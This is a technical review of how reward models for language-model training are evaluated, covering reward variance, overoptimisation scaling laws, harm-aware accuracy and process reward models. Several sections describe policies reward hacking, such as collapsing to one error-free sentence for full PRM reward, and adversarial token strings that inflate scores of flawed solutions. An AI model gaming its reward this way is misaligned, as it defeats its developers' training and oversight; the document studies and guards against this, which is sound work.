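Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) suggests this may be one reason benchmark scores predict training poorly, and recommends that benchmarks also test whether the size of a score is meaningful. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the distance between scores affects the speed of training.

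Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes answer y to a given prompt, and r(y) the reward model's score for it. The policy's average reward V and the reward variance are

V = sum over all answers of π(y) r(y)

reward variance = sum over all answers of π(y) (r(y) − V)²

Training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises V fastest. This direction, the gradient, is

gradient of V = sum over all answers of π(y) (r(y) − V) ∇log π(y)

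where ∇log π(y) is the change in the parameters that makes answer y more likely. If all the answers that the policy is likely to write score close to V, every term in the sum is close to zero. The gradient is then tiny even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. More precisely, its length is at most the standard deviation of the rewards times a factor that depends only on the policy.

A small gradient would matter less if it grew quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't. The time needed to raise the ground-truth reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

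(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer.

Suppose a policy writes three answers with equal probability, and two reward models score them as follows:

| | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst answer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| Middle answer | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Best answer | 1 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
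| Ranking accuracy | | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.20 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while model B swaps the two worst answers. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. Training changes the logit at the rate π(y)(r(y) − V). For the best answer, this rate is 0.01/3 = 0.0033 with model A and 0.63/3 = 0.21 with model B. Model B scores the worst answer slightly above the middle one, but training with it makes both less likely. At the start of training, the policy's average true quality rises 45 times as fast with model B as with model A.

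In best-of-N selection, model A is at least as good as B. Both pick the best answer when it is available, but when only the other two are available, A picks the better one and B picks the worse one. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This helps explain why benchmark scores predict selection better than training.

Comparing reward variance makes sense only if the reward models use the same scale, because multiplying all of model A's scores by 50 would remove its disadvantage. Razin and colleagues therefore normalised the scores first. Even then, a reward model can have low variance if it uses most of its scale for answers the policy rarely writes. For example, model A might give 0 to gibberish, 1 to polished textbook solutions, and close to 0.5 to everything this policy writes.

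### Testing the effect of reward variance

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open language model, on general requests from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used ArmoRM, the reward model that labelled the Magpie pairs, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models, and made a sixth by compressing the ground-truth scores without changing their order.

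| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in ground-truth reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of answer. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with the average of variance and accuracy.

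These rank correlations are less decisive than they look because they come from only six reward models. Among the five trained ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the models in exactly the same order, so these five can't show which of the two matters. The negative correlation for accuracy also depends heavily on the sixth model, which Razin and colleagues built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. They acknowledge that accuracy can correlate differently with training results in other sets of reward models.

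The sixth model is still a good test of the theory. Its ranking is perfect by construction, yet it raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models. In the first few passes through the data, training with an imperfect reward model raised the ground-truth reward faster than training with the ground truth. This advantage may not last, because the ground-truth reward levels off sooner with an imperfect reward model and can eventually fall.

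### What changes when the algorithm rescales rewards

GRPO, the algorithm behind many of the reasoning experiments in earlier sections, divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group. If a group contains the three answers from the example once each, the advantages are:

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst answer | −1.22 | −0.59 |
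| Middle answer | 0 | −0.82 |
| Best answer | +1.22 | +1.41 |

The large difference in spread is gone. The policy's true quality now rises 22% faster at first with model A, so the perfect ranking is an advantage again. The proofs by Razin and colleagues don't cover this kind of rescaling, and their main experiment used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the spread. Their GRPO experiment tested whether the best reward model depends on the policy and didn't isolate the effect of variance.

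Rescaling enlarges every difference in the scores, including those unrelated to quality. If a change in wording can move a score by 0.02, it can reverse model A's ranking of the best and worst answers, and GRPO would then train the policy towards the worst answer at full strength. The same change would hardly affect model B's preference for the best answer. A reward model's usefulness for GRPO therefore probably depends on how much of the spread in its scores comes from differences in quality, which neither ranking accuracy nor reward variance measures by itself.

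Rescaling can't help if every answer in a group has the same reward, which is common with answer checkers. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the variance of a reward of 1 or 0 is p(1 − p), which is highest when the policy is right half the time. If it is right only 1% of the time, all eight answers in a group are wrong in 92% of cases, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Training on very hard problems can therefore be slow even with a perfectly accurate checker.

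### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which answers the policy writes, so the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly. Suppose one reward model for the egg problem gives high scores only to correct solutions written as equations, and another only to correct solutions written in sentences. A policy that nearly always writes in sentences gets the same low score from the first model for almost every answer, so it learns very slowly. A policy that nearly always writes equations learns slowly from the second model for the same reason. Razin and colleagues prove that which reward model works better can depend on the policy, even when the two policies start with the same average quality.

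They also trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, so the one with the highest score was not always the best. The reward model with the lowest score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it did not produce the best ground-truth results because it was inaccurate. High variance is useful only if the reward model also ranks answers reasonably well.

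Low variance could explain why reward models from another lineage trained the Tulu policy badly. Malik and colleagues cite the theory but don't report the variance of their reward models, so this is a guess.

The evidence is mixed on whether testing reward models on answers from the policy they will train makes benchmark scores better predictors of training results. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's answers with the policy's own, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and the correlation with best-of-N results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Their ten reward models share a base model and differ only in how many training labels were flipped. The models may therefore have differed in overall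 accuracy but not in which policies' answers they scored well, which would hide the benefit of using the policy's own answers.

Which of two reward models produces the better policy can also change during a single training run. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares off-the-shelf model verifiers with versions trained to judge better, using policies with 4 billion parameters rated by Elo, a score based on pairwise comparisons. When the verifiers reasoned before giving a verdict, the policy guided by the trained verifier peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy guided by the off-the-shelf verifier. When the verifiers answered directly, the policy guided by the trained verifier stayed ahead throughout. In a separate comparison of saved versions of one verifier, the most accurate version on a fixed test was not the best for training.

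### Some errors do no harm

Ranking accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rate of change, π(y)(r(y) − V), to work out which mistakes matter for a simplified policy and a single prompt.

A wrong score does little harm if the policy almost never writes the answer, because π(y) is then close to zero. It also does little harm if the score is below the average V, because training then makes the answer less likely. The exception is an answer of the highest true quality, which training should make more likely.

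The most familiar harmful error is a very high score for a bad answer, which the policy then learns to produce. A middling score for a bad answer can also do harm if the policy already produces that answer often. Training raises that answer's probability first, and the policy may keep producing it for a long time before it finds a better one.

For the same reason, an error in the reward model can help. Suppose 1% of a policy's proofs are complete, 30% have a small gap and 69% are worthless, with true qualities of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average is −0.44. With accurate scores, the rate for complete proofs is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, while the rate for proofs with a gap is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as high, so the policy learns to write proofs with gaps. Once nearly all its proofs have gaps, the average is close to 0.8, complete proofs are only slightly better than average, and the policy hardly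 ever writes one. If the reward model wrongly scores proofs with gaps at −1, only complete proofs score above average, and the policy moves directly towards them. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

This matters for rewards that give partial credit, such as a reward for passing some of a program's tests. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. In one version it earned 0.5 for each instruction it followed, and in the other it earned 1 for following both and nothing otherwise. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the policy could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases partial credit succeeded and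 the all-or-nothing reward failed, so starting difficulty isn't the only factor.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned their analysis into a new measure. Let y⁺ be the better answer in a test item and y⁻ the highest-scoring of the worse ones. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts the item as correct if r(y⁻) < r(y⁺). Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

r(y⁻) < max(r(y⁺), V)

where V is an estimate of the average score of the policy's own answers to the prompt. Suppose the policy's answers average 0.6, and the reward model gives the better answer 0.4 and the worse one 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because an answer that scores 0.5 won't become more likely.

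To test the measure, they trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the policy's improvement than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model by harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the possible gain. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, so the results for a single policy could be due to chance. The improvement over ordinary accuracy is more credible because it also appeared with other prompts, another ground truth and a GPT model as the judge. Results with GRPO were similar, so rescaling the rewards doesn't seem to make ranking accuracy a good predictor.

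Harm-aware accuracy may suit mathematics less well than chat. In a mathematics item the better answer is usually correct, so no answer has a higher true quality. If the reward model scores that answer 0.4 and the policy's average is 0.6, training makes a correct solution less likely. Shang and colleagues themselves make an exception for this case, yet the reward model still gets full credit. A reward model that scored all the stored answers below the policy's own answers would get 100%, however badly it ranked them.

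### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Reward models that write out their judgement offer another way to improve the prediction, because researchers can check the stated reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. A reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. Ranking accuracy counts this judgement as correct, although a policy trained on such judgements might learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

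Two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences (74.7% and 74.1%). A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. RRM-32B gave wrong reasons in 59% of the cases where its verdict was right, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

Lai and colleagues therefore count a judgement as correct only if both the verdict and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.95 with the trained policies' average performance, compared with 0.37 for the verdict alone. The published figures are consistent with a sample of seven reward models, all used to train the same policy: RRM-32B and six Qwen3 models, four of which Lai and colleagues had trained further. The last two columns of the table show the correlations without RRM-32B, calculated from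 the published scores of the other six models.

| Benchmark | Verdict only, all seven | Verdict and reasons, all seven | Verdict only, without RRM-32B | Verdict and reasons, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The stricter score remains ahead on all three benchmarks, but most of its advantage on HelpSteer3 depends on a single reward model. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether a reward model's reasons agreed with them, so the score may partly measure how closely a reward model's reasoning matches Gemini's.

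A controlled comparison gives better evidence that a reward model's reasons matter. Lai and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes, either on verdicts alone or on both verdicts and reasons. At the larger size, training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Policies trained with the reward models that had also learned to give the right reasons averaged 59.7 and 61.7, about 2 points more than the 57.6 and 59.4 for policies trained with the verdict-only models.

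The gains came almost entirely from chat. The untrained policy averaged 68.7 across three tests: two years of AIME, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. All six policies with published results scored lower after training. Across these six, the correlation with performance on the three tests is 0.54 for the stricter HelpSteer3 score and 0.45 for the verdict alone, but six policies are too few for that difference to mean much.

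### How much of this applies to reasoning?

Most of the training evidence comes from general requests, and in three of the six studies another reward model stood in for true quality.

| Study | Reward models used in training | Policies | Measure of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 1 | Score from another reward model |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | 1 | Votes from chatbot users |
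| Malik and colleagues | 17 | 1 | Average of nine tests |
| Razin and colleagues, main experiment | 6, plus the ground truth | 1 | Score from another reward model |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | 4 | Score from another reward model |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | 1 | Average of eight tests, including mathematics and code |

The theory of reward variance applies to any subject, but the correlations between benchmark scores and training results may not. A reward model that favours a pleasant style may be partly right in chat, where many answers are acceptable and quality varies gradually, but in mathematics the same preference can reward wrong answers. Reasoning policies also often train on problems they rarely solve, where a few wrongly rewarded answers can outnumber the right ones. A benchmark could therefore predict training results less well in mathematics than in chat, as Wen and colleagues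 found. It could also predict them better, because correctness is easier to define than human preference.

None of the six studies trains a policy with a process reward model, so they don't show whether a higher F1 on ProcessBench leads to a better policy. The unsupervised PRM from the first section stood out in training but not in best-of-8 selection, which is a reason not to assume that a higher score does.

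A study of reasoning could measure success more directly than most of these, because an answer checker can mark the trained policy's answers to new problems. The main obstacle is the number of training runs. A correlation of 0.4 needs about 25 reward models to be significant at the 5% level, and each reward model needs at least one run per policy.

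## What happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model?

Training against a reward model usually improves a policy's answers at first. Later, the reward model's score can keep rising while the ground-truth reward (the quality we want) stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Wen and colleagues conclude that ranking accuracy may not fully reflect overoptimisation.

A fixed test set can't reveal overoptimisation, because its answers date from before the training. Suppose one in 10,000 of a policy's solutions to the egg problem ends with "Checking again, every step is consistent", and the reward model scores any solution with that sentence close to 1, right or wrong. A test set with 2,000 of the policy's solutions has an 82% chance of containing none with the sentence, so the reward model can get a perfect result. But training rewards the policy each time it writes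 the sentence, so eventually nearly every solution may end that way. Selecting the highest-scoring of many solutions can cause the same problem. In best-of-10,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one solution has the sentence.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality with human judges would have been too expensive, so they replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

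To measure how far a policy π had moved from its starting point π₀, they used the KL divergence:

KL = sum over all answers of π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

For best-of-N it depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

This gives 1.2 for best-of-8 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. With d = √KL, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly it bends down later. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 8 answers gains 0.80, the best of 148 reaches the peak of 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gains only 0.66, less than the best of 8. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

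Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, an extra

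Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Such noise makes the gain smaller than it looks but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may reward length well beyond the point where it helps. A test set that resembles the training data measures the noise but not this second kind of error.

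### What later studies added

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the results of DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

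Using several reward models helps more. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then rewarded the policy with either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Neither rule led to overoptimisation in best-of-N, even at N = 12,500, and the final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model.

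In PPO training, the ensemble reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which significantly reduced quality. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. An ensemble protects only against faults that differ between its members. If all five learn from the same data that boxed answers are good, even the lowest of their scores will favour a boxed answer.

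More data allow the policy to move further, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Optimising a policy against a reward model can be modelled as picking the best of many random draws. The best of m normally distributed draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the average, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. Moving the policy much beyond a KL divergence of log M from its starting point therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the attainable gain by only 41%.

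In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other answer's, so a comparison carries no information about answers outside the data. A reward model that learned to check arithmetic would break this assumption, so the law may be too pessimistic for mathematics.

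Developers can also retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Retraining it k times would add βd log k to the final gold score under Gao and colleagues' formula, if α and β stayed the same each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adapts the reward model continuously, using the policy's internal states. One of its examples is a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

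### *Reward Under Attack*

Most of this evidence concerns general requests. The most detailed test of PRMs is *Reward Under Attack*, by Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and two sizes of Skywork's PRM in three ways, each putting more pressure on the PRM than the last. They scored each solution by its lowest step score for Qwen, because that PRM looks for the first error, and by its last step score for Skywork, because that PRM estimates the chance of success.

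The first test, PRM-BiasBench, uses solutions from ProcessBench that GPT-4o changed in eight ways. Four kinds of change keep the meaning and should not change the score, while the other four should lower it. GPT-4o also checked the changes, and people reviewed cases where the score moved by more than 0.5. The table shows the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
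|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

In the second test, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They used eight solutions to AIME 2024 problems for the search, then tried the strings on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The best string raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork PRM's score rose from 0.320 to at most 0.389, and Qwen's from 0.287 to at most 0.309.

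In the third test, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using only a PRM's scores as the reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step.

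Tiwari and colleagues then rephrased the Skywork-trained policy's answers to AIME 2025 problems. The untrained policy's answers averaged 0.246, the trained policy's 0.641, and the rephrased answers 0.472. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

This drop is about eight times the 0.02 drop from rephrasing the fixed ProcessBench solutions. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from Skywork PRMs of different sizes. Still, a developer who had seen only the fixed test would have concluded that wording hardly mattered, and would have missed that a policy can learn wording during training that does matter.

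### Do PRMs only detect fluency?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing instead of verifying reasoning. The first test only partly supports this, because a pure fluency detector would not respond so differently to errors and to rephrasing. Qwen's average score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution and by 0.78 when the solution gained a false assumption, but by only 0.01 after rephrasing.

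Skywork's weaker reaction to false assumptions also has a less worrying explanation. Its PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, which may hardly change if an assumption doesn't affect the calculation. In the published example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, and the calculation then goes on as before.

It is unclear which PRM is better at detecting that a solution belongs to another problem, because the paper's results are contradictory. According to the main text, Skywork's score usually drops by about 0.8 when the question is swapped, while Qwen's hardly changes. In the summary table, however, Qwen's average drop is larger, at 0.32 compared with 0.20 for Skywork.

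The second test used very few solutions, and only the smallest of the three PRMs was easy to fool. The larger Skywork PRM was harder to fool, which suggests that size helps, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish this.

The training test is the most serious evidence, but it shows more about the PRMs than about the policy. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost none of the AIME problems, so its accuracy might have stayed near zero even with a perfect reward. A run with an answer checker as the reward would have settled this. Whatever the policy could have learned, the PRMs failed by giving high scores to answers that were nearly all wrong. Better reasoning can't explain the part of the gain in score that survived rephrasing, since accuracy hardly rose.

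The collapse with Qwen's PRM happened because "no wrong step" was the whole reward, and had little to do with fluency. The policy settled on a sentence that contains no error, so the PRM, which looks for errors, correctly detected none. Giving no reward to answers without a conclusion would have blocked this shortcut.

Training on a PRM alone is also unusual. According to *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using PRM scores naively as absolute rewards can lead to reward hacking, so its method lets the correctness of the final answer dominate. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, a method for code that rewards the reasoning only if the program passes execution.

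A PRM can train a policy successfully without reference answers. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM that explains its judgement of each step before giving an overall verdict. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate a stronger model's solutions, then trained it on 17,000 problems with the PRM's verdict as the reward. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when an answer checker supplied the reward. Random rewards, an important control for a Qwen model, brought no improvement. The PRM's lead over the answer checker is less certain, because it amounts to one problem on each of the two AIME tests.

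This PRM could be exploited too. Rahman and colleagues gave a reward only if the solution contained exactly one marked answer and nothing after it. Without such format rules, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps and training failed.

Small policies can also learn from rewards for steps if the problems are easy enough. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems. A program, not a PRM, rewarded the policy for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution. Accuracy rose from 33.1% to 63.7% with this reward, and to 53.8% when only the final answer was rewarded. Part of both gains may be due to measuring the starting score without letting the policy reason first.

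Training on steps alone improved the final answers but made the reasoning worse. In a sample of 45 questions, the share of solutions with valid reasoning fell from 56% before training to 22% after. The policy had learned to write long solutions with many matching calculations, some of them redundant or contradictory. With a 10% weight on the final answer, accuracy was slightly lower, at 61.1%, but 60% of the solutions had valid reasoning.

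### Training a PRM against an adversary

One way to address these failures is to look for a PRM's weaknesses while it is still in training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a second language model, the generator, to alter correct steps so that they contain errors the PRM will miss. The generator receives a reward of +1 if the PRM accepts the faulty step, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM receives +1 for a right judgement and −1 for a wrong one. The two models take turns training, and half of the PRM's examples are correct steps so that it doesn't learn to reject everything.

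The generator's errors become harder to spot. In a problem about rolling a die, it first miscounted the odd faces and later took a plain average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one. A program labels each altered step by comparing its numbers, nouns and order of operations with a reference solution, so it could mark a valid alternative as wrong.

Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on MATH with GRPO, using the finished PRM as the reward. The last column of the table shows the average of their five tests.

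| Reward | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% | 46.4% |
| Right final answer | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% | 49.8% |
| PRM trained with an earlier method, ReST-MCTS | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% | 52.5% |
| Adversarially trained PRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% | 56.9% |

A 4.4-point gain over the earlier PRM is substantial, and it held on all five tests. But the table gives only the accuracy after training, so it doesn't show whether the policy would have started to exploit the PRM in a longer run, which is the main question about overoptimisation.

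The gains were smaller when the PRM guided four already trained models as they solved problems. Juneja and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.4 points over the ReST-MCTS PRM, but the scores they list for the individual tests give about 2.3. They also argue that PRMs trained on fixed data lose their value as the guided model gets stronger. That argument depends heavily on an average of 72.6% for Gemma 3 27B with the ReST-MCTS PRM. The printed averages seem to weight each test by its number of problems, and on that basis 72.6% is probably a misprint for 82.6%.

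The trained PRM still missed some errors. For example, it accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series that doesn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect the generator rarely produces errors of this kind. Adversarial training can only protect against the faults the adversary finds, and a policy in training may find others.

### Can a benchmark predict overoptimisation?

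Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for test items that would predict overoptimisation without any need to measure it each time. Kim and Kang had earlier developed RewardMATH. They started by defining a degree of overoptimisation, γ. Let f(d) be the curve of the true reward and g(d) the curve of the reward model's own score, with d = √KL as before. Then

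γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f)

A γ of 0 means the two curves coincide. If the true reward follows the earlier invented curve, d(1 − 0.25d), and the reward model's score follows the straight line g(d) = d, then γ is 0.68 for N up to 1,024.

They measured γ for 14 reward models, including several PRMs, by drawing 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and using the accuracy of the selected answers as the true reward. Reward models with a lower γ gave better results in both best-of-64 selection and PPO training. The link with best-of-64 on MATH-500 is almost guaranteed, because γ comes from the same kind of selection on the same problems. The link with PPO is more informative, and its r² (the share of variation explained) is above 0.7.

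They then built 16 benchmarks from the same problems and calculated how well each benchmark's scores predicted γ. The table shows eight of them, with MetaMath-Mistral-7B as the policy that generated the answers.

| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Scoring | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a human | One from an early GPT-4 (as in RewardBench) | Right above wrong | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an early GPT-4 | Right above wrong | 0.18 |
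| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from Gemma 2 27B | Right above wrong | 0.50 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | Right above wrong | 0.82 |
| One from GPT-4o in three styles | One from GPT-4o in three styles (as in RM-Bench) | Average of nine pairs | 0.41 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from various models | Right above all wrong | 0.94 |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | All right above all wrong | 0.94 |
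| Three from various models | Three from various models | Average of nine pairs | 0.89 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that right and wrong solutions should differ in little except correctness, that each benchmark item should involve several comparisons, and that the solutions should come from many models. Restyling one solution three times is a poor substitute for three different solutions. For code, a benchmark built this way also predicted best-of-16 results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did.

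The results fit the complaints about RewardBench's mismatched solutions, but they don't show whether variety or taking both solutions from the same model matters more. None of the 16 designs combines the two by taking a right and a wrong solution from each of several models.

Kim and colleagues also warn against designing a benchmark only to predict γ. The designs that predicted γ best, with an r² above 0.9, were not the best at predicting PPO results. One of them had an r² of 0.74 with PPO results, while the best design for PPO exceeded 0.83. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

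However, with only 14 reward models, an r² of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.94, so the difference could be chance. It could also come from how γ was measured. Best-of-N depends on which answer scores highest, and requiring the right solutions to beat all the wrong ones tests that. PPO learns from all the scores, and the average over pairs predicted its results better. The advice is sound either way, because a benchmark tuned to one way of optimising may not suit another.

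### A stress test before use

A good benchmark can rule out weak reward models, but only optimising a policy against a reward model shows whether the policy will exploit its faults. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend a trial training run before anyone relies on a PRM. Plotting a best-of-N curve first takes less compute, and requires a few hundred problems with reference answers and many stored solutions to each. If accuracy falls as N grows while the reward model's score rises, the reward model can be rejected without a trial run.

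Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 scored answers for each reward model. Coste and colleagues used values of N up to 12,500 for 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor with a policy of only 1.4 billion parameters. Several reward models can score the same stored answers, so only the scoring has to be repeated.

This first stage covers little of the distance that a policy can travel in training. Best-of-12,500 has a KL of 8.4, while some of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs went beyond 150. Reaching a KL of just 20 by selection would take about 1.3 billion answers per question. The second stage therefore has to be a real training run, with the intended policy, algorithm and type of problem. The problems should be ones that the policy sometimes solves, or accuracy can't show whether the reward helps. Developers would track at least these measurements:

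| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Reward model's score and accuracy on separate problems | The score rises while accuracy stalls or falls |
| Score after rephrasing | A much larger drop than for the untrained policy's answers |
| Answer length and share of answers with a conclusion | A sudden change in either |
| Validity of the steps in a sample of right answers | Fewer valid solutions, even if accuracy rises |

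An answer checker can measure the policy's accuracy, as long as its results don't affect the reward. A second training run that uses the answer checker as the reward shows whether the policy could have improved at all.

Developers should stop the run when accuracy falls below its peak by more than chance can explain and stays there for the next few checkpoints. On 500 problems, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 2 points, so a single drop of 1 point could easily be chance. Developers should also choose the stopping point on one set of problems and report the accuracy on another.

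Crude faults appear quickly. The policy trained with Qwen's PRM collapsed within 100 steps, and so did Rahman and colleagues' training without format rules. A short trial could have caught both with a small fraction of the compute needed for a full run. But a trial shorter than the planned training run can't rule out slower failures.

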